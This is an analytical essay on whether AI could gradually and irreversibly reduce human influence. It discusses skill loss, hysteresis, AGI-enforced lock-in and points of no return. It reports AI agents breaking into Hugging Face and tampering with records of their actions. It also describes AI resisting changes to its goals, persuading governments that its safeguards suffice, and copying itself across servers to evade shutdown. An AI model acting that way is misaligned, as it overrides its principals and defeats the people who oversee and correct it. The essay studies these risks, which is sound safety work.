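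Experiments give stronger evidence that AI can weaken skill. In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), cited by Park and colleagues, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than a control group on a later exam without it. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and their scores did not fall. The 21 per cent drop in endoscopists' detection of adenomas is more worrying because it concerns experienced professionals, but it comes from an observational study of only 19 doctors. Neither study shows whether the skill would return with practice. A three-year study of satellite navigation users found that heavier use was associated with a larger decline in spatial memory (a correlation of −0.68), which suggests that some losses can build up over years.

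### From individuals to a civilisation

A person can lose a skill without losing influence. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go wherever she wants using satellite navigation. Losing a skill reduces people's influence when they need that skill to understand their situation, judge what they want or act on it. For example, an endoscopist who can no longer recognise an adenoma cannot tell when the AI has missed one.

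People could also lose influence without losing any skills. In the imaginary country, the workers might be as capable as ever, but AI does their jobs more cheaply and the government no longer needs their taxes. The main claim of *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what institutions need from people, so even strong evidence of lost skill would not test it.

Sharma and colleagues suggest one connection between the two levels. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. Suppose journalists who let AI decide what matters in a story can publish five times as many stories as those who decide for themselves. Readers might then get news that reflects few journalists' judgement, even though every article has a human author. A study of individual conversations cannot show whether this is happening, because that requires comparing what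 the teams produce with what their members value.

Better evidence would come from studying institutions. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much of the economy's income goes to AI, how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI, and how much of the most popular culture is still produced by people. Researchers could also study whether governments respond less to the public as they rely less on wage taxes. Oil states offer a rough comparison, but many had weak democratic institutions before the oil money arrived. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one.

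### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this account. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Inventing a method, building a useful product and changing an organisation to use it each take time, and inventing methods faster does not remove the obstacles to the other two steps. They expect people and organisations to stay in control of advanced AI, and controlling it to become a growing part of many jobs.

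Their restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), emphasizes deployment. AI affects society when somebody uses it, so companies, governments and individuals have many chances to shape its effects. The limits on AI's power also lie largely outside the technology. Even an AI system that diagnoses better than any doctor cannot prescribe drugs unless a hospital and the law allow it. Institutions can also be very slow to change. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the cost.

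Slow adoption would give people more time to notice a loss of influence and respond. But *Gradual Disempowerment* is about deployment, and it predicts that people will use their authority to adopt AI. A hospital that lets AI prescribe may treat twice as many patients, which would give its rivals a reason to do the same. The two papers disagree most about whether organisations will keep people in control when doing so becomes expensive. Control by "people and organisations" could also mean control by a few executives, which would leave most people with less influence.

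*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first", but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The history of electricity is more reassuring about speed than about dependence, because electric motors still needed people to decide what to do with them. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement, though he doubts that any laboratory breakthrough could suddenly put everyone out of work.

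### Laws, and AI that helps people

A second objection is that people can legislate. Voters in the imaginary country could tax AI companies, limit political advertising and require human officers in the police. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this too shifts the burden to the state, just as its reasons to serve people are weakening. Countries also compete, so a government that keeps people in its army or civil service may fear falling behind one that replaces them with AI.

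This reply is stronger against payments than against laws that preserve the state's dependence on people. A government that pays a basic income can still ignore its citizens, whereas human police officers can refuse its orders. Voting may also be more powerful than the reply implies. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and can't threaten to strike, but politicians in many democracies work hard to please them. However, their influence relies on elections that others help to defend, and it might not survive if nobody else had economic power either. Legislation therefore looks most promising while people still have other ways to pressure a government.

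AI could also make people more capable. Narayanan expects this, and urges people to build skills that complement AI. A resident who could never have read a 900-page planning proposal can ask an AI system which pages affect her street, then object before the deadline. Design can also prevent some of the harm, as it did for the students who received hints in Bastani's experiment.

Park and colleagues tested a related idea by giving the people in their model two skills. People's total ability rose slightly when AI took over one skill and they spent the time saved practising the other, but they lost both skills when AI became good at both. This result follows largely from the assumption that there are only two skills, so it does not show whether people will keep finding new ones.

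Even a very helpful AI system mainly strengthens the deliberate kind of influence. It can help the resident write a better objection, but it gives the government no new reason to need her. The developer can also use AI and may be able to afford much more of it. If both sides improve equally, the resident is better informed but no more likely to win.

### A threshold or only a decline

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes losses of human influence that reinforce one another, but reinforcement alone does not imply a threshold. As with the research loop, the losses would keep growing only if each unit of lost influence led to at least one more. If each unit led to only half a unit more, an initial loss of 10 per cent would level off at 20 per cent. There is a rough estimate of the feedback's strength for the research loop but none for society, where the strength probably differs from country to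 country.

A threshold could also appear without any reinforcement. Suppose a ruler needs 20,000 soldiers to crush a mass protest, but only 1,000 would obey the order. AI weapons and surveillance gradually reduce the number needed, but the protest remains safe until that number falls to 1,000. The ruler can then crush it, and the public suddenly loses its last resort for influencing the ruler, even though the technology improved steadily.

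*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how many small disruptions can gradually weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. For example, a city's engineers might forget how to run the water supply by hand, and the city might not find out until years later, when the AI system fails. The timing of the catastrophe would then depend as much on when the system failed as on how the engineers' skills declined.

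The enrichment paradox contains a threshold for skill, and its position depends on how skilled people are when they start to delegate. Treating it as a threshold for influence would require showing that people's say over institutions depends on the skills they are losing.

The decline might also stop partway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled when AI could do half of all jobs, employers and governments would still need people for the other half. If progress continued, people could lose most of their influence without passing any threshold. A society that lost 5 per cent of its remaining influence every year would have about a third left after 20 years and less than a tenth after 50, without a sudden jump in the loss from one year to the next.

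## What would make a loss of influence irreversible

A society that had lost most of its influence might still get it back. Whether it could depends partly on what "irreversible" means, since people use the word for four different situations:

- Nobody could undo the loss, whatever they did.
- People could undo it, but only at a cost they would not accept.
- People could undo it eventually, but not in the time they have.
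- Somebody could undo it, but those who want to will never be able to, and those who are able to will never want to.

Human extinction is the clearest case of an irreversible loss of influence, because no people would remain to regain it. Civilisation might still return, though. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill guesses that if most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation while the Earth was still habitable. If none did, he guesses there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. A claim that a loss is permanent therefore has to specify what would be lost, such as human influence or civilisation itself.

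Lost skills can almost always be recovered, since somebody once acquired them without a teacher, but cost is a more common obstacle. Suppose a safety agency has replaced its 300 inspectors with AI, and training new ones would take six years and $200 million. The agency could afford this, but every year it has something more urgent to spend the money on. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, argues that institutions can fall below a level of human capacity from which they would never choose to rebuild, because rebuilding competes for money with AI systems that already do the work. The paper assumes this level and does not measure it. An agency might also change its priorities and fund the training if its AI missed a fatal fault.

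Whether a country could take back control of a power grid run by AI depends partly on how much time it has. Engineers ran grids without AI throughout the twentieth century, so a country could do so again. Suppose it would take three years to train operators and replace the control software. With planning, a government could make the change one region at a time, at a price that voters might accept. But if the AI failed suddenly, hospitals with four days of generator fuel could not wait three years. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that communications need electricity and that repair crews need communications, so a blackout can obstruct its own repair. A fallback helps only if it still works under the conditions that caused the failure. For example, a manual for running the grid by hand would be of little use in a blackout if the only copy were online.

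Faster technological change would make more losses of influence irreversible. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which a century of progress happens in ten years. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, thought that a decision made in 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Institutions usually learn by correcting their mistakes, which works badly if they have to make the next irreversible decision before they have noticed the last mistake.

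The grid could also stay under AI control because its owners profit from the arrangement and the public, which wants human operators, has no say. Similarly, some people who have lost a skill may see no reason to practise it, while others may want to but be unable to get the training. Forethought's essay on path-dependence notes that defining lock-in as a state nobody can escape would exclude societies whose rulers could change them but never will. The result is the same for everyone else in those societies. But predicting that rulers will never change their minds requires a reason to think their motives will last.

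### Low influence now, low chance of recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki use H for how much effective influence people have at a given moment, from 0 for none to 1 for a great deal. They use Q for the probability that people keep or regain meaningful influence once some hazardous process has begun, such as the transfer of government decisions to AI. The probability of permanent loss is therefore 1 − Q. H can be low while Q is high. For example, an occupied country in wartime may have almost no say over its own affairs and still be likely to regain it.

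Suppose one country hands its ministries to an AI system during an emergency, and H falls to 0.1. Elections continue, officials keep practising their jobs, and the arrangement expires after a year unless parliament renews it, so Q might be 0.95. A second country delegates less, so H is still 0.6, but it dismisses its officials and gives the AI's owner a veto over any change, so Q might be 0.5. People in the second country have far more influence today but are ten times as likely to lose it for good. Neither H nor Q has an agreed scale, so nobody could measure these values in a real country.

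A low Q is only a forecast, so it doesn't show that a loss of influence is permanent. Thirty years without recovery wouldn't show it either. Anyone who calls the loss permanent would still have to explain why every realistic way for people to regain influence will remain unavailable.

Q can also mislead people who are comparing policies. Suppose there are ten crises across 100 possible futures, and people recover from eight of them, so Q is 0.8. A safety measure then prevents six of the recoverable crises and one of the unrecoverable ones. Three crises remain, and people recover from two. Q has dropped to 0.67, even though the chance of permanent loss has fallen from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

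Recovery can still succeed at one level after failing at another. Chin and colleagues give the example of the Titanic, which could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but not with five. After the collision the crew could not save the ship, but with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation they could probably have saved the passengers.

### Hysteresis

Fertiliser running into a clear lake can turn it murky. The lake may then stay murky after the fertiliser has fallen to its earlier level, because the plants that kept the water clear have died. This is hysteresis, a system's failure to return to its earlier state when the conditions that changed it are reversed. A short equation shows how it could happen to human influence:

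dx/dt = p + x − x³.

Here x is human influence and p stands for the conditions that favour it, such as how much employers and governments need people. The left-hand side is the speed at which influence changes. Zero is the midpoint of both scales, so a negative x means weak influence. The term x is a reinforcing loop. Above the midpoint, people can use their influence to gain more, for example by passing laws that protect their say. Below it, their weakness leads them to lose more. The term −x³ is a balancing loop that grows stronger far from the midpoint and stops x from rising or falling without limit.

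When p is 0, influence settles at 1 if it starts above the midpoint and at −1 if it starts below. The table shows how influence changes in a society where it starts at 1 and conditions slowly get worse, then slowly improve.

| Conditions, p | Influence, x, settles at |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 |
| −0.40 | −1.16 |
| Back to 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 |
| 0.40 | 1.16 |

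Influence collapses when p falls below about −0.385. For positive x, the two loops together can push influence up by at most 0.385, at an x of about 0.58. If conditions pull down harder than that, influence falls at every positive value of x until it reaches the lower state. Likewise, it recovers only when p rises above about +0.385, so returning p to its starting value of zero does not restore it.

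Even in this equation, the loss need not be permanent. Influence could recover if conditions improved far enough beyond their starting point, or if p returned to 0 and an emergency effort pushed x above the midpoint, after which x would climb to 1 unaided. If p dropped suddenly from 0 to −0.4, influence would take about 17 units of time to fall from 1 to the midpoint, and people who restored p before then would regain all the lost influence. The equation does not specify the length of a unit, which could be a week or a decade.

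The equation illustrates a possibility, and nobody has fitted it to data. It also represents everyone's influence as a single number. If the true equation were dx/dt = p − x, influence would fall as conditions worsened and recover as they improved. Whether hysteresis is a real danger therefore depends on whether losing influence makes people lose more of it, and by how much.

### Skills and institutions

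Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, gives a reason why this might be true of skills. The model follows people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems, z, on a scale from 0 to 1. It grows when they explore, meaning that they diagnose problems, test ideas and revise their work, and it decays when they don't. With the values that Battu uses for illustration,

dz/dt = 4s z²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z,

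where s is how much people explore. The z² is the important part. It means that an hour of exploration builds much less ability when there is little ability left, because learners need mentors, working routines and institutional memory. If beginners instead gained ability fastest, recovery would be smooth.

People in this example explore at 0.85 without AI, and the heaviest use of an AI that explores for them cuts this to 0.25. When exploration is below 0.5, ability declines towards zero from any starting level. If people then stop using AI, their ability recovers to 0.95 only if it is still above about 0.046, a threshold found by solving the equation. If it has fallen below that, it keeps declining even without AI.

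So the model has a trap, but with these values a population that kept even a tenth of its ability would recover unaided. If people had explored at only 0.6 before AI arrived, the threshold would be about 0.21, which is much easier to fall below. Battu has not calibrated the model to any real workforce. *The enrichment paradox* similarly models recovery from complete dependence as very slow but not impossible.

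For people below the threshold, taking the AI away is not enough to rebuild their skill. Battu suggests apprenticeships, protected time for practice and a rule that people attempt a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer. All of these need an institution willing to run them, so the loss of institutions is probably harder to reverse than the loss of skill. A retired inspector can teach 20 new ones if there is still an agency to employ them and a law that requires inspections.

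### Economic and military leverage

People with leverage can use it to get more, as when workers strike for the vote. If a government stops needing them as workers, soldiers and police, they lose the leverage they would use to recover their influence. This is the most worrying form of the reinforcing loop in the hysteresis equation.

A group that gains a temporary advantage could use it to secure a longer one. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a world government that is fairly sure of keeping power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40.

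This can lead to permanent rule only if the rulers keep getting better at holding power, so that their risk of failure keeps falling. If the risk stays at 10 per cent at every step, the government has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten steps, which would take more than 10,000 years, but it will certainly fall eventually. If the risk halves at each step, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the chance that the government never falls is about 81 per cent.

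Military technology could also make an early inequality permanent. If defence took far fewer resources than attack and this remained true, countries could keep whatever they held at the time. Forethought suggests that this might apply to other star systems, though it would depend on technology that nobody has built. In that case, a group that was ahead for a few years when space settlement began could keep its share indefinitely.

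### AI systems that resist change

An AI system that pursues a goal may have a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because it would then be less likely to achieve the original one. Whether real systems act on this reason depends on how developers train them and what access the systems have. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 tried to tamper with records of their actions, but people found out and regained control.

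Recovery would be harder if copies of a system were running in many countries, or if people could not manage without it. A government might be able to switch off the AI that ran its grid but be unwilling to, even if the AI did not resist, because the blackout would kill more people than the AI's mistakes.

In its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, states that regaining control of an AI system could be expensive or even impossible. It adds that some experts find a loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to take seriously.

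### AI that preserves a regime's goals

Rulers die, their successors want different things, and officials disobey. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove all of these obstacles. Forethought retells the argument with a single dominant power that wants its constitution to last forever:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
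2. It makes all military and police AI systems obey the constitution and prevents anyone from building systems that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. As its AI systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goal.

The last step has no human equivalent. It would be like a court calling the people who wrote a constitution as witnesses centuries after their deaths. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's AI systems would obey it.

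Copying protects well against random damage. Suppose a regime keeps five copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of corruption in a decade, and repairs any copy that disagrees with the majority. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more copies are corrupted in the same decade is about one in 100,000. But copying does not protect against a flaw in the original, since all five copies would share it.

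Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in when its long-run outcome was uncertain and the range of likely outcomes has since become much smaller. Under this definition, society can keep changing after lock-in, as long as it stays within the smaller range.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* adds several more mechanisms. If people stopped ageing, the same leaders could rule indefinitely. If Stalin could have trained an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the army and the police with copies of it. Rulers might also choose the values of future generations, many of whose members would be AI systems. They would not need to watch citizens they had designed to be loyal. Ordinary people might make their own political or religious beliefs unshakeable. Eventually there might be no important inventions left that could threaten the power of whoever was in charge.

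History has never settled into a permanent state, which seems to count against the possibility of an irreversible outcome. MacAskill replies that an unpredictable process can still settle, as a roulette ball eventually does. Overall, he expects events this century to reduce the variance in how good the long-term future might be by about a third, so most of it would remain.

Step 1 of the argument requires developers to solve the alignment problem, at least to the extent that they can give an AGI a complicated goal and be sure it has learned the right one. If they can't, the regime's constitution may mean something different in practice from what the regime intended. If they can, they could just as easily build an AGI that protects people's right to change the constitution. Lock-in of this kind would then result from somebody's choice, and preventing it would depend on who gets to choose.

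Holden Karnofsky argues that this century could shape the very long-term future, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### What undoes lock-in

In 1974 East Germany amended its constitution to declare that it was allied with the Soviet Union "forever and irrevocably". In January 1989 its leader, Erich Honecker, said that the Berlin Wall would still be there in 50 or even 100 years if the reasons for it remained. The Wall opened that November, and by the following October the country no longer existed.

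East Germany had about 90,000 full-time secret police, and it collapsed only because several things went wrong for it at once. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev would not send troops to save it. Hungary opened its border with Austria, so East Germans could reach a richer rival state that gave them citizenship. In Leipzig around 70,000 people marched, and the security forces did not shoot. Then a government spokesman who had not read his notes properly announced that new travel rules took effect immediately. Crowds went to the crossings, where guards without clear orders let them through.

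AI would have removed some of these causes. An AI spokesman would probably have got the date right, and AI guards would not have hesitated in front of a crowd. But AI in East Berlin would not have changed Gorbachev's policy or stopped Hungary from opening its border. A regime that depends on a patron, or has neighbours its citizens can escape to, is exposed to decisions it doesn't control. One case can't show how often reversals happen, and no historical case can prove that an arrangement will last forever.

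Rivalry is among the strongest forces against lock-in, and a single world power would be dangerous partly because it would have no rivals. But rivalry also gives countries a reason to replace people with AI, and rivals may bring down a regime without giving its people any more influence.

Mistakes would be less likely to undo a regime if AI systems planned better than people and made fewer errors. The errors most likely to survive are those in the original design. A constitution written today might guarantee rights to "every person" without saying whether that includes an AI copy of a person. The regime would then have to revise the text or enforce an answer its founders might have hated.

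Outside shocks, such as epidemics, droughts and new inventions, have ended many regimes. Forethought expects advanced technology to make most such shocks predictable and manageable. Even a shock that could not be managed might not help people much. If a solar storm destroyed the data centres that ran an AI regime, it would also destroy the systems that ran the hospitals and the grid.

AI could help people relearn skills they have lost. In Battu's model, people explore more when an AI system offers competing explanations and leaves the judgment to them, so their ability rises as they use the system. But relearning restores only ability, so the inspectors in the earlier example would still need an agency with the power to act on what they found.

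Whoever holds power could also return it voluntarily. A dictator might decide to give it up, although Forethought thinks that people who seize absolute power are more likely than most to be cruel and to want to keep it. A benevolent AI system might return decisions to people as they became ready to make them. For example, it could hand over control of the electricity grid one region at a time and stand by in case the new operators got into trouble.

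The possibility of such a gift raises Q, the chance that people regain their influence, but gives them none in the meantime. Until the handover, they would be relying on what Barry called luck, because the system would make the decision. If they wanted to run the grid in a way that the system thought was a mistake, they would also have to hope that it still judged them ready.

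## Whether there is a point of no return

A point of no return is the time after which a stated group can no longer make a significant difference to a stated outcome. It can come well before the outcome itself. For example, vaccination almost always saves a person bitten by a rabid dog if it starts before symptoms appear. Once they do, the disease is nearly always fatal, even if the patient has only a fever so far. Whether AI development has a point of no return depends partly on how abruptly people's chances to change the outcome run out.

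### Too late before the takeover

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), was writing about careers. Someone who wants to make AI safer and spends six years getting qualified may finish too late to help, so it seems sensible to ask when AI might take over. Kokotajlo thinks this is the wrong date to ask about. What matters is when the people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so, which could be years before any AI system holds political power. He gives three scenarios:

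- A laboratory has a superhuman AI agent that it keeps confined, because nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the aims its developers intend. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The laboratory could oppose those systems only with its own, which is just as unsafe. The conquest might take years, but nobody could prevent it.
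- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy, and their abilities are improving much faster than safety methods. They make so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow progress or keep AI out of powerful positions. A movement to do this would have had a better chance earlier.
- AI is still unimpressive except at persuasion. The factions with the most money and data have the best persuasion tools, and public debate has become so tribal that governments and AI companies ignore warnings about AI. The people giving the warnings may also have become worse at finding the truth.

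The case for a point of no return is strongest in the first scenario, because the rival developers impose a deadline. In the other two, the obstacle is what people believe and want, which can change after an accident or an election. Those scenarios involve a point of no return only if opinion changes too slowly to matter.

Kokotajlo credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the same idea about catastrophes in general. Ord's example is climate change, where the effects come so long after their causes that people could lose the chance to prevent a disaster decades before it arrives.

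In a follow-up, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could come before AI has noticeably sped up the world economy. Speeding up the economy requires new products, new factories, and AI workers that cost less than people. Political influence might require much less. In one of his scenarios, an AI system costs $10,000 per hour of thought, far too expensive for most jobs, but it is clever enough to persuade the government that its safeguards are sufficient and that the researchers who disagree are hysterical. Kokotajlo says the point of no return could also come years after growth takes off.

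He also says the point of no return probably won't be a single day. People might lose influence over several years, and the loss might already have begun.

### The ball and the net

Zack M. Davis, a writer on LessWrong, accepted that the time to prevent something comes before it happens. But in the discussion of *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he objected that a point of no return is relative to somebody's plan rather than a feature of the world, because it depends on who is acting and what they can do.

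His example is a falling ball that weighs 1 kilogram. When it becomes too late to keep the ball off the ground depends on how someone would stop it. If they use a net that breaks above a certain momentum (mass times speed), the point of no return is when the ball exceeds that momentum. Ignoring air resistance, gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to the ball's speed every second, so its momentum after t seconds is 9.8t kg·m/s. A net that can stop 20 kg·m/s fails after 2.04 seconds, and one that can stop 40 fails after 4.08. A ball dropped from 100 metres lands after about 4.5 seconds, so each net has a different point of no return before the same landing.

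Kokotajlo replied that he agreed and had not made this mistake. His definition referred to a particular group, "we AI risk reducers", whose influence might shrink.

Davis was not satisfied, because he expected influence in the real world to be too complicated for anyone to usefully pick out a point of no return. If one did exist, he thought, that would be surprising and would need explaining. He also argued that anyone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think most of the chances had already gone, some when OpenAI was founded, some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. In his view, a future historian could date a takeover exactly, but not the moment when it became too late. Kokotajlo had mentioned gradual loss at the end of his essay, but Davis thought influence is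 actually lost gradually and that a single date could only approximate the process.

Kokotajlo answered that he measured the loss against the influence people have today. Even if they had far more in the past, the point of no return comes when they lose most of what they have now.

Davis is right that a date means little unless it comes with a group and a means of acting. Once these are specified, the date is a matter of fact, just as a town's distance from a given village is a fact, even if it is 10 miles from one village and 50 from another. In the same way, the weaker net fails after 2.04 seconds, and a person who believes it is stronger will still drop the ball.

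The harder problem is deciding which actions count as available. For practical purposes, they have to be actions that people know about or could discover in time. Another participant pointed out that, in the broadest sense of "could", there is never a point of no return, because somebody could always type out the code of a safe superintelligence, even though nobody knows what to type. Under the practical definition, a point of no return can move. A new safety technique may postpone it, and a group that loses its funding may reach it sooner.

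Working out the point of no return first and then using it to decide which net to buy would also be circular. It is better to compare how much extra time each net would give. The stronger one gives an extra 2.04 seconds, which is useful only if somebody can get it into place within 4.08 seconds of the ball's release.

### How long governments could still act

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) narrows the question to whether the world's major governments could still restrain AI development if they came to believe it was too dangerous. He considers whether they could do this through an international agreement to halt advanced AI development, proposed by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. Countries would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that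 could undermine the ban, and inspect one another.

The agreement would work much better before anyone had trained a dangerous model. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Developers make many copies during training, and the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. No known method would let a country prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Governments would therefore have to monitor even small groups of chips, which is far stricter monitoring than the agreement requires today.

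Better algorithms would weaken the agreement more gradually. According to estimates that Barnett cites, the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors can find any group of more than 100. Algorithms would have to become 1,000 times as efficient before somebody could train the model in secret in the same length of time. That would take 6.3 years at the slowest rate and 1.7 years at the fastest. If inspectors could find any group of more than 10 chips, it would take 8.4 or 2.2 years. The point of no return for the agreement therefore depends on the quality of the inspections, but even more on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers have not estimated precisely.

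Barnett lists 15 developments that could defeat the agreement. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including progress in algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips that governments cannot track and society's dependence on AI. The other four are reversible, and most are political. AI companies could lose some of their influence over politicians, for example, and countries that refuse inspections could change their minds. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites even though they deeply distrusted each other.

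This makes the political obstacles in Kokotajlo's second and third scenarios look less final. A government that cannot pass a law this year may be able to pass it in three years. But somebody may release a dangerous model in the meantime, and the law would then no longer achieve anything.

Some options might remain but cause terrible harm. If a dangerous AI system could copy itself from one server to another, shutting it down might require extreme measures. Barnett cites a study of high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which could disable electronics over a large area, and notes that even these might fail because some data centres have shielding. A government with only this option left would not have passed the point of no return in the strictest sense, but it would have run out of measures that its citizens were likely to accept.

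Barnett finds no clear point of no return for any of the 15 developments. Nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many. He recommends that governments act early with measures, such as tracking chips, that would cost relatively little now and make restraint possible later.

### Cliffs and slopes

A single date is more useful in some situations than in others. Let V be the most that available action can change the probability of a good outcome, and let t be the number of years from now. Say that V starts at 0.30, because the best available policy would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 80 per cent. It might then decline steadily, like a slope:

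V = 0.30 · exp(−t/5).

Or it might stay almost level for several years and then collapse, like a cliff:

V = 0.30 / (1 + exp((t − 5)/0.2)).

The date at which it becomes "too late" depends on how small V has to be before people stop calling it significant.

| V falls to | Years on the slope | Years on the cliff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.10 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.05 | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 17.0 | 5.7 |

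On the cliff, people who disagree about whether the standard should be 0.10 or 0.01 still agree about the date to within about six months, so people with quite different standards would all find that date useful. On the slope, the same disagreement moves the date by more than 11 years. Davis's criticism applies there, because the date mostly reflects the standard somebody picked.

Kokotajlo's choice to measure from today's influence is a problem on the slope, because the date keeps moving later. If the point of no return is when V has fallen to a third of its present value, it is 5.5 years away. For someone who asks again in five years, it will still be 5.5 years away, because the slope always takes the same time to fall by two-thirds. Influence would fall to almost nothing without the date ever arriving. On the cliff, people who ask today and people who ask in four years both get a date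 about 5.1 years from today.

The shape of the decline also affects plans. Suppose a student can train for either four or six years to work on AI safety, and her contribution will be proportional to V when she starts. On the slope, V is 0.13 after four years and 0.09 after six, so the longer training makes sense if it would make her 50% better at the job. On the cliff, V is 0.298 after four years and 0.002 after six, so no plausible gain in skill would make up for the delay.

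But she can only plan around a cliff if she knows when it will come. If it is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years, the expected value of V falls by 0.03 each year, from 0.30 now to 0.15 in five years. The world may therefore contain a cliff even though the best plan treats it as a slope, since each year of delay lowers the expected value. Davis's distinction between the world and the plan is useful here, and it also supports Barnett's advice to act early.

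These curves are illustrative, since nobody has measured V or knows its shape. Real developments could resemble either one. Publishing a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could leave governments that had good options with almost none within hours. Hysteresis could also produce a sudden drop. The spread of chips and the loss of human skills look more like gradual slopes.

V can also rise again. Researchers may discover better safety methods, or voters may elect a government that takes the risk more seriously. If V drops to 0.01 during a political deadlock and returns to 0.15 after an election, the deadlock was not a point of no return.

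### Vague boundaries

If human influence declines gradually, there may be no fact about exactly when it becomes too late to recover it. Similarly, nobody can name the second at which day turns into night, but noon is clearly day and midnight is clearly night. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough of them does. Philosophers disagree about whether words like "day" and "heap" have sharp boundaries that nobody can know or no sharp boundaries at all, but on either view the clear cases remain clear.

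On the slope, the best available action is worth about 25 percentage points after one year and 0.2 after 25 years. People therefore have real choices after one year and almost none after 25. People can agree on this without agreeing about year 9. Chin and colleagues similarly write that human control is "not a binary state", which still allows for a large difference between having most of it and having very little.

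Kokotajlo gives the example of European expansion. In about 1000, it was unclear whether Western powers, Eastern powers or neither would dominate the world. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, controlled the oceans and had forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. He thinks that by then others could do little about it. The world's options had changed since 1000, though no single year made the difference.

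He warns against relying heavily on such comparisons, and this one also shows that whether it is too late depends on which outcome is meant. By 1700 it may have been too late to prevent a period of European dominance, but Indonesia and the Philippines still became independent in the 1940s.

People can make a precise rule even when the boundary is vague. People mature gradually, but many countries let them vote from their eighteenth birthday, because the law needs a line somewhere. Governments could likewise set a specific limit, such as an amount of computing power, well before the region where it might be too late to act. That limit could be useful even if nothing special happened there.

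### Russell's two transitions

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described two thresholds in a July 2026 podcast interview, according to Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* (2026). The first is the loss-of-control transition, when AI systems are capable enough to achieve their objectives regardless of what people want, and "we no longer have a say in what happens". Russell added that such transitions are not sharp.

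The other point of no return comes earlier and is harder to notice. It happens when the time left before loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem, which is how to keep such systems safe. Russell said that most of the people he talks to think this has already happened.

Gardels's headline makes a stronger claim, that AI has already entered the first transition. He points to the incident earlier that month in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But people investigated that incident and regained control, so they could still influence what happened. In the remarks Gardels quotes, Russell describes the first transition but does not say it has already happened.

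Whether the earlier transition is a point of no return depends on whether anyone can slow AI development down. If loss of control is 6 years away at the present speed and the control problem will take 10 years to solve, people are already well past Russell's earlier transition. But if governments halve the speed of development and work on the control problem continues as before, loss of control is 12 years away, and the problem is solved two years before then.

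Delay makes this harder. After four years at full speed, loss of control is 2 years away and the solution is 6, so development would have to slow to less than a third of its present speed. The real point of no return comes when even the strongest slowdown that governments could impose would not be enough. With these figures, it comes at the following times:

| Slowest speed governments could impose | Latest time to start |
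|---|---|
| 60 per cent of the present speed | Now |
| Half | 2.0 years from now |
| A quarter | 4.7 years |
| A tenth | 5.6 years |
| A complete stop | 6.0 years |

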